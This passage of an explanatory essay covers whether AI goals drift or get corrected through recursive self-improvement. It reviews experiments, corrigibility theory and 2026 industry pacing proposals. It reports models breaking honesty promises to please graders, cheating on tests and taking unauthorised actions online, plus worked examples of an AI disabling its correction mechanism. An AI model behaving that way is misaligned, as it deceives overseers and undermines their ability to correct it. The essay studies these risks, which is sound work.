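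The researchers then varied across histories whether a program had to pass the updated tests before a model could edit it further or before it could run. The table shows the results for all 72 histories six generations after the rule changed.

| Tests for the program that the model edits | Tests for the program that runs | Unsafe programs | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 32 |
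| Updated | Old | 22 | 32 |
| Old | Updated | 0 | 72 |
| Updated | Updated | 0 | 72 |

Starting each edit from a safe program had no effect by itself, because the unsafe program still had the best recorded score and so kept running. Zhang and colleagues saw the same failure when they used selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 histories, an unsafe program was still in use after 100 edits, even though the archive contained a correct one. Selecting programs by the updated tests replaced all 22. However, six of the 48 selected programs were still unsafe on combinations of events that those tests didn't include.

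An AI with limited computation has a reason to rely on old scores, since retesting a whole archive whenever the world changes takes a lot of computation. In a larger set of 288 histories, programs that had to pass full tests in every generation all ended up correct and used over 43 percent less computation to run than the originals. This figure excludes the computation used for testing. If a program runs only a few times before its successor replaces it, the tests can use more computation than the improvement saves. This would be normal in a fast intelligence explosion, because each version would soon be replaced.

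A program can also stay unsafe when the rules haven't changed. If the current program and every proposed replacement fail their tests, the system must either pause or choose a program to run anyway. In all 14 such cases, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, while going back to the original restored safety. Going back works only if the original still passes the tests, so it needs checking too.

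Models also produced safe programs more often when they edited the original program instead of a later version. In one experiment, models had six generations to repair 42 programs that had already failed. Fourteen were still unsafe at the end when the models edited the failed programs, but only one was when they edited the originals. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs either way. In a longer experiment with programs that handle users' consent, 33 percent were safe after 12 generations when each generation edited the last, compared with 90 percent when each edited the original.

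This supports the earlier argument that an AI should derive each new proxy from its full goal and not from the previous proxy. But the comparison with self-improvement is limited, because an AI can easily keep a record of its original goal, whereas one that always went back to its original code would lose most of the improvements it had made since.

### Agents that become less safe through experience

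An agent can also change for the worse simply by learning from its work. Shao, Ren and colleagues call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2026). They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and found risks in all four. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security flaws when they created or reused tools. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds earn good ratings, so it starts giving refunds nobody asked for.

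That agent's records contained a pattern that was true but incomplete, and they didn't show what the refunds cost the company. The agent drifted even though nobody had rewritten its goal. A friendly AI that learned mainly from its own successes could drift in the same way, particularly if the harm took longer to appear than the praise.

Bad test feedback can also have lasting effects. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which later versions of a system inherited the flaws this feedback had introduced, and kept them even after further rounds on clean tests.

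### Trying to measure goal drift

A permission rule is either broken or not, but goals can shift without breaking any particular rule. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, try to measure this directly. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. The model answered each one and then revised its answer for up to 20 cycles, with feedback on quality and on any rules it had broken. After each cycle, the researchers compared the new answer with the first one and calculated a "Goal Drift Index":

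0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in statistical distribution + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

They derived the weights from a small set of examples that people had labelled. If the index rose above 0.44, the process stopped.

| Type of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
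| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Most violations on truthfulness tasks were fabrications (91) or overconfident answers (48). The model improved least on these tasks, where quality is also hardest to check.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the gains in quality with the accompanying drift. The first improvements brought little drift, but by the second or third cycle the trade-off was noticeably worse. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, which would capture most of the benefit.

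It is doubtful whether the index measures goals. If the model replaces a long program with a short one that does the same job, the changes might be 0.1 for meaning, 0.3 for distribution, 0.8 for format and 0.5 for vocabulary, which gives an index of 0.35. That is above the average for programming, although the goal is the same. On the other hand, changing a single line of the water AI's code could cut off water to half the town and barely affect the index. Correcting a wrong answer also counts as drift, because the index measures change from the first answer.

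The process was set to stop if drift rose above 0.44, so the finding that average drift stayed below that level is less impressive than it looks. The paper reports no run without the safeguards, so it can't show how much they helped. It also gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another. The results are still a useful warning that an AI monitoring its own goals with a simple index could get both false alarms and false reassurance.

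### What reinforcement learning teaches a model

The experiments on rewriting software leave out reinforcement learning, one of the main ways AI companies improve their models. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An AI could copy a written statement of its goals into a successor, but if it trains the successor this way, the successor's actual goals will depend on what the training rewards.

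A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

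The researchers then put both copies in a situation where they could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They repeated this with snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise if the grader supposedly rewards task completion | Broke the promise if the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
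| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late snapshot could be very honest or very dishonest, depending mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. The models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

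The o3 snapshots came from a training run without any safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. Safety training might not solve the problem, though. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that optimizes for graders' approval will do so on safety tests too. If developers retrain it after a failure, it may learn only what graders check for in that situation. This is one way a successor could pass a friendly AI's tests and behave differently afterwards.

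vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Both results can be right if the effect depends on how a company trains its models. Two theoretical studies also suggest that variety matters.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if the AI is initially very unlikely to reason that way. Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds. If they all use one type of task, a trick that works only on that task and a general strategy of guessing what the grader will reward can each earn reward in every round. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 types of task, each trick can earn reward in only 10 rounds, but the general strategy can still earn it in all 1,000.

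Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general mathematical framework to explain why traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

But doing what the developers intended is also a general strategy, so variety alone can't explain why training would favor pleasing the grader. When the grader makes mistakes, only a model that pleases the grader gets full marks. An AI that trains its successor in a hurry, with graders that use little compute and that it hasn't checked carefully, would produce more of these cases.

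Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good traits. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe how OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios, which improved the models' results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. These improvements are encouraging, but they don't show whether a model has become more truthful or has learned that graders reward truthfulness. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to models trained this way would help to tell which.

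### Is the starting point friendly?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July 2026, has some of the best evidence on how close current models come to being friendly. In it, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

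METR assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

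The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that none of the conclusions changed.

For recursive self-improvement, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that safety disappears as the model improves. A friendly AI would need to be safe because of its goals, and METR has the least confidence in the part of the argument about the model's goals.

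Known incidents also give some reason for doubt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic partly blames its own operational security. But it also identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both would be especially damaging in an AI that has to decide whether its own next version is safe, because it would have a task to finish and could talk itself into approving the rewrite.

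### How much the experiments say about the full scenario

The loops in these experiments are short. In Zhang and colleagues' largest experiment, all 288 histories with full testing ended with a correct program after 12 generations. That result is compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent per 12-generation history. If failures were permanent and occurred at that rate, only about 42 percent of histories would still have a correct program after 1,000 generations. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation reflects, because the 288 histories involve only four kinds of task and three language models. The 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine form a branching tree, so its best agent has fewer than 80 ancestors.

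In most of the experiments, the language model that edits the program stays frozen, so it has the same values and judgement in the twelfth generation as in the first. A successor with damaged goals never judges the next rewrite. The experiments therefore leave out what may be the most important way for errors to build up, and they probably understate goal drift.

But frozen models also can't get better at catching mistakes, so the experiments might be too pessimistic. The evidence that more capable models would do better is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired failed programs more reliably than weaker models did, but GPT-5.6 Sol also produced all 22 of the unsafe programs that survived 100 edits.

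Reliance on benchmarks is a further limitation. Zhang and colleagues could retest programs and fix nearly everything because they knew exactly what counted as permission, and they assumed that the tests were correct. No comparable test exists for whether an outcome is good for people. Without one, measurements quickly become doubtful, as SAHOO's drift index shows.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether an AI with good goals would try to protect those goals. The small experiment with editable value statements is the most relevant, but its results were ambiguous. In the others, researchers or fixed rules decided which changes to keep, so the agents' own goals had little influence on the outcome.

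These AI systems also didn't have to choose how much checking to do. Researchers set the tests, the number of generations and the stopping conditions, so nobody has measured how an AI would trade safety against speed. A small extension of Zhang and colleagues' experiment could measure this. Researchers would give the model a fixed budget to divide between testing and further edits, add a rival that is improving at the same time, and record how much of the budget the model still uses for testing as the rival catches up.

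## Whether errors in an AI's goals correct themselves, and how outsiders can correct them

Those experiments don't show what happens to an error in an AI's goals when the AI that has the error also builds and judges its successor. It might notice the error and repair it, or protect it and add new ones. A simple rule makes the disagreement easier to state:

next generation's error = a × present error + b

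The error is the share of what people value that the AI's goals would sacrifice, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each rewrite multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error of b. The table assumes that the first version has no error and that b is 0.01.

| a | Error after 10 generations | After 25 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
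| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

If a is 0.9, the error settles at 0.1, where each generation repairs as much error as it adds. If a is 1.1, the error passes 1 after 26 generations, so 11.6 is far beyond the range where the rule makes sense. Nobody has measured a for a real AI, and it may not be possible to express the error in an AI's goals as a single number. Still, much of the dispute about whether a friendly AI would stay friendly is about whether a is above or below 1.

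If an AI copies its present goals perfectly into its successor, a is exactly 1, because it also copies every mistake that earlier versions made. With a b of 0.01, the loss is then total after 100 generations. To get a below 1, the AI has to compare its present goals with something else, such as a record of the original goal or the wishes of the people it serves. The size of b also matters. If a is 0.9 and each rewrite adds 0.05, the error settles at 0.5.

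### Why errors might shrink

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, argued in 2017 that *a* could be below 1 for a wide range of AI designs. His argument is about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct, change or stop it. In his broader use of the word, a corrigible AI also helps people find its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

Suppose an AI is slightly wrong about what its overseers want. If it simply pursues what it believes they want, it will want successors that share its error. A corrigible AI will instead want successors that serve the overseers' real preferences, and it knows that the overseers would like it to understand those preferences more accurately. It can help them look for the error without knowing where the error is. For example, an AI that runs a town's water supply might wrongly believe that residents care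 more about low bills than about clean water. It could still predict that they would want to hear about a plan to stop testing the water.

Christiano thinks such predictions are fairly easy. For example, an AI can predict that people don't want it to lie to them and that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. A more capable AI should be even less likely to get this wrong. Developers then wouldn't need to give the first AI exactly the right values, because any roughly corrigible AI would move towards better ones. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam.

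An AI can still leave the ravine. Suppose that a is 0.9 for errors below 0.3 and 1.1 for larger ones. An AI that starts with an error of 0.2 improves until its error reaches 0.1, while one that starts at 0.31 gets steadily worse. An AI that has settled at 0.1 also gets steadily worse if a single bad rewrite adds 0.25. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of such a rewrite, the AI has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 generations without one. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind could have this effect, and that corrigibility learned in training might fail in unfamiliar situations.

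Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is compatible with Christiano's 2017 argument, which applies only to an AI that is already corrigible enough.

A friendly AI has its own motive to find errors before it passes them on. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that it might find a general solution to the safety problem soon after it exceeds human level, which would bring b close to zero from then on.

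Millidge also sees a disadvantage for friendly AI. It is hard to imagine greater intelligence distorting a goal like making paperclips, but serving human values is a complex goal that can go wrong in many more ways. A motive to find errors also helps only with errors that the AI recognises. If its goal leaves out clean water, the AI has no reason, by its own judgement, to put it back. Christiano's argument avoids this problem because a corrigible AI checks its goals against what its overseers want.

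Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, has sketched a mathematical reason for optimism. Goertzel imagines an AI whose goal includes improving that goal in keeping with its spirit. This produces a series of goals that plausibly approaches a limit, by the measure of distance Goertzel proposes. Late in the series, each goal would be almost the same as the next.

Goertzel's illustration is the Koch snowflake, a curve that begins as a triangle and gains smaller and smaller spikes on its sides. After a hundred rounds, another round makes almost no visible difference. But a series of changes can converge far from where it began. If the first rewrite changes a goal by 0.1, and each later rewrite changes it by 90% as much as the one before, the changes can add up to 1, even though the fiftieth is smaller than 0.001.

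Goertzel admits that the sketch doesn't show that an AI starting with human goals would end up with anything people would recognise or care about. Only a late version of the AI could take reassurance from it, about its own successors. Whether the changes level off also depends on what one measures. The snowflake's area settles at 1.6 times that of the original triangle, but its outline grows by a third every round, without limit.

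### Why errors might persist or grow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its good goals, partly because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. If the water AI wrongly believes that a pump is reliable, it learns otherwise when the pump breaks. If its goal counts only half the households, it can run the system for years without seeing anything that conflicts with that goal. So a may be well below 1 for errors in its beliefs and still be 1 or more for errors in its goals.

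Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and the intelligence it produced was also good enough for flying to the Moon. The goal of leaving many descendants did not carry over as well, since people who understand evolution still use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar when an AI becomes much more capable than it was during training. Its skills will keep working in new situations, but goals that only looked good during training may not.

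An AI with slightly wrong goals has a reason to defend them, because Omohundro's argument for goal preservation applies to wrong goals as much as to good ones. A more capable AI is also better at hiding an error from people who would remove it. Even if the error doesn't grow, its consequences can get worse, because a more capable AI finds more extreme ways to pursue the same goal.

Corrigibility could itself drift. One critic of Christiano's argument imagines an AI that decides to always help its supervisor, unless the supervisor someday tries to hurt a certain other person. The exception seems harmless because the AI doesn't expect this to happen, but the AI is no longer corrigible. The critic concedes that this is a made-up story about an AI with humanlike thoughts, but thinks the argument that corrigibility strengthens itself is one too. Developers could train such exceptions away if they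 had a reliable way to measure corrigibility, but nobody has one.

The comparison with evolution is weak because developers can, though imperfectly, examine an AI, ask it questions and halt it before it builds a successor, none of which evolution could do with brains. People can also provide the correction that the physical world doesn't. If residents complain that they have no water, an AI that treats complaints as evidence about its goal will learn from them, much as it learns from a broken pump. But an AI that only tries to avoid complaints may learn to suppress them. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training, which is a reason to worry about AIs learning to suppress complaints.

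### How to find out who is right

Researchers could try to estimate *a* directly. They would give a model a small, known error in its goals, let it train a successor as it sees fit, and measure the successor's error. They would also need a comparison model without the planted error, to estimate *b*.

Suppose the planted error is 0.2 and the comparison model's successor has an error of 0.01. If the other successor's error is 0.19, a is 0.9, and if it is 0.23, a is 1.1. Measurement noise could easily hide this difference, but after five generations the errors would be about 0.16 and 0.38.

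The two sides also expect a to change in different ways, so a single value of it would not settle the dispute. Christiano's argument implies that a should fall as models get better at predicting what their overseers want. Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments imply that it should rise once models understand their own goals well enough to protect them. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with models of increasing capability. They could vary the size of the planted error to see how wide the ravine is. They could also vary whether the model believes people will inspect its successor, because a model that repairs its successor's goals only when it expects an inspection isn't corrigible.

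The main obstacle is measuring the error, since nobody has an exact test for good goals. Yudkowsky would also question whether a good result carries over to more capable AI. In this view, a model might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then draw very different conclusions from the same principle once it can reason about it better. A low value of a in today's models would be encouraging evidence about the early generations of self-improvement, but much weaker evidence about the later ones.

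### Making an AI accept correction

People can reduce how much of the error in an AI's goals carries over from one generation to the next by finding and removing part of it in each generation, but only if the AI lets them. An AI that preserves its goals tends to resist correction, even if it is not hostile to people.

Suppose the water AI expects to achieve a value of 100 if it keeps its present goal, and 40, measured by that same goal, if people change it. It estimates a 20 percent chance that they will. If it leaves the correction mechanism in place, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40, or 88. Disabling the mechanism prevents the change but reduces the value by 1, to 99, so the AI disables it. The calculation is the same whether its present goal is good or badly wrong.

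In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues analysed a proposal to compensate the AI for what it loses when people correct it. Suppose the AI expects a utility of 100 if left alone and 40 if corrected. A bonus of 60 for being corrected makes the two outcomes equal, so the AI has no reason to resist. The bonus has to be exactly right. If it is 70, the AI gets 110 when people correct it, so it will try to provoke a correction it doesn't need.

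Even an exact bonus doesn't make the AI value people's ability to correct it. The AI doesn't mind being corrected, but it will leave the correction mechanism out of its successor if that saves a little computation.

Another approach is to make the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as information about that goal. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Carrying out the plan regardless is worth 4 on average. If people know which case is true and can veto the plan, the average rises to 8, so the AI wants them to have a veto.

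This incentive weakens as the AI becomes a better judge than its overseers. If people veto every bad plan but also half of the good ones, the average falls back to 4 and the veto no longer benefits the AI. If the AI uses a slightly wrong method to infer what people want, it may also become confident in a wrong answer and stop accepting correction. Christiano raised this objection to designs in which an AI accepts correction only because it helps with another goal.

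A newer design lets an AI refuse any change to its goals without penalty. It scores the AI's work by how well the AI would be expected to do if it refused, and adds a tiny reward for accepting. Since the score for its work is the same either way, the AI does its job as well as before and accepts the change. The design requires an AI that cares only about its score for the current step, because an AI that looked further ahead would again have a reason to protect its goals. Developers would still have to train an AI that really has this goal.

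Some researchers propose making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal can conflict with it. They disagree with Christiano's view that training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences is enough to make it corrigible. An AI with only this goal would serve bad overseers as readily as good ones, so whether it is friendly depends on the people in charge of it.

Corrigibility can also make it harder for AIs to cooperate. Two friendly AIs might agree to check their successors properly instead of racing. But if people can override any promise an AI makes, the other AI can trust that promise only as far as it trusts those people. One answer is for the people to make a binding agreement first, such as a treaty, and then tell their AIs to carry it out.

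### Parts that the AI may not rewrite

Developers could also let an AI rewrite its tools, memory and planning methods but not the top level, which stores its goals and approves changes. Errors elsewhere could then not damage the standard by which the AI judges its next rewrite. Because the top level would never change, developers could study it thoroughly before the AI starts rewriting itself.

The fixed top level has to be good from the start, because the AI can't repair it. It also falls further behind the rest of the system with every generation. A top level that can reliably evaluate a simple planner may be unable to evaluate one a thousand times more capable. Allowing people to update the top level would help with both problems, as long as the AI doesn't influence their decisions.

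It may also be hard to limit self-improvement to the levels below a fixed top level. In an online discussion, a researcher suggested working on AI with a fixed learning algorithm general enough to produce very powerful systems, since its safety might be easier to prove. A researcher who studies tiling agents replied that if people don't understand what such an algorithm learns, they can't rule out that it produces agents inside the system with their own views on self-improvement. Proofs about what the algorithm would eventually learn wouldn't help much, because any interesting system would take too long to reach that point. An AI can also get around a fixed top level by building a separate system that doesn't have one.

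### Small changes that people can undo

Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, proposes limits on the whole process. Self-improvement should stay within the bounds of the AI's tasks, of ethical rules that apply to all tasks, and of its limited resources and knowledge. Each change that the AI makes to itself should be:

- fine-grained, so that it affects only a small piece of knowledge
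- additive, so that it doesn't overwrite what was there before
- tentative at first
- rated over time by how well it works
- revertible

For example, the water AI might learn that opening the northern valve early prevents low pressure in the evening. It would add this as a new rule next to the old ones, simulate the result before acting on the rule, and rely on it more as the evidence accumulates. If the rule causes trouble, the AI drops it and still has everything it knew before. The AI doesn't need to prove in advance that the change is good. Steunebrink cites an existing system, AERA, as a demonstration that an AI can be built on such principles.

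This method keeps b low in the error rule by making small changes, and keeps a below 1 by removing changes that work badly. It works best when harm appears quickly and is reversible. It wouldn't catch a flaw that shuts off the water after 917 days, and a later rating can't undo the contamination of the town's only reservoir. Many small changes can also add up to a large one that nobody has rated as a whole. The method probably slows self-improvement, although Steunebrink's slides include no measurements of this.

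Steunebrink doesn't expect outside control to last. To control a powerful system, people would need to be at least as powerful, so an AI that becomes much more capable than humans has to control itself. Its ethical constraints must therefore become stable before it can physically stop people from pressing the off switch or talk them out of it. Until then, its teachers should test repeatedly whether it understands how a chain of actions can end up violating those constraints. This schedule would be hard to meet in a fast intelligence explosion, where an AI that people can easily switch off might very soon become one that they can't.

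### How often people would have to review the AI

Staged human review means that an AI can't move on to the next stage until people have examined it. Suppose that a is 1.1 and b is 0.01 without any review, and that each review removes half of the error:

- If people review every generation, the error never exceeds about 0.02.
- If they review every fifth generation, it climbs to about 0.31 before each review.
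- If they review every seventh generation, it eventually passes 1.

So imperfect reviews can be enough if they are frequent. With a review in every generation, people need to remove only about 18 percent of the error each time to keep it at or below 0.1. If they remove less than about 9 percent, the error grows without limit.

Frequent reviews are hardest to arrange in a fast intelligence explosion. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, a review every three months would miss all the generations after the tenth. People can probably find a smaller share of the error as the AI becomes more capable. AI assistants could help the reviewers, but they might have the same errors as the system they are checking.

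Reviewers need access to a company's internal work, including its unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computation. The first two are particularly useful here, because if AI did more of the research while oversight stayed the same, people would review a smaller share of what goes into each successor.

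### Pauses and waiting periods in 2026

In late 2026, AI companies began to slow parts of their own work. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

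The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay and can keep finding better methods.

Anthropic's six-week pause could succeed even if it barely delays the next model. If Anthropic uses the time to give that model better goals, the model will pass on smaller errors to whatever it helps build. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the alignment improved. Some commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether this was a real pause or a normal gap between training runs, in which Anthropic would use its chips for later stages of training.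 Others replied that Anthropic would lose a lot of trust if it had announced a fake pause.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

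A waiting period limits how many generations of models can follow one another in a year when each helps to build the next. A 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The wait gives people time to review each model before it influences its successor, which delaying a single training run doesn't. But the rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company might be able to make many smaller improvements without waiting.

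Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses are not independent evidence, since any mistake in the forecasting model would affect both.

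In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. None of these waiting periods would provide that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would be enough to reach a dangerous level. In that case, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

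Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and the United States to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disagreement is partly about politics, but it also depends on how hard the safety problem is. A moderate slowdown could help a lot if a year or two of work is enough to make AI reliably corrigible, but a four-month delay achieves little by itself if that work takes ten years.

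Another weakness of voluntary delays is that each company decides for itself when to slow down and when to resume. After earlier temporary slowdowns at AI companies, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Limits on capability

*People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with OpenAI on November 30, 2026, calls for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would apply to several companies, which could pass each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as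 a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair worry about limits that can keep moving, unless the companies decide in advance what evidence would justify each move.

Limits on capability also require a shared measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so to limit capability, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity. Unlike a limit on computing power, this limit would also account for improvements in algorithms, which let a company build a better model with the same chips.

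Anthropic replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if used as a limit. Perplexity covers only pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and keep improving its models' capabilities in later stages.

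Ivanov estimates the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open models that reason before answering, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models improved overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If this also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the other methods.

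A shift towards reinforcement learning could harm an AI's goals more than the loss of accuracy in the measure would. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of training can teach a model to care about what its grader rewards. A cap on perplexity alone might therefore slow the growth of capability while increasing the error that each generation adds to the AI's goals. Adding a limit on reinforcement learning, or tests of the finished model, would reduce the incentive to make that shift.
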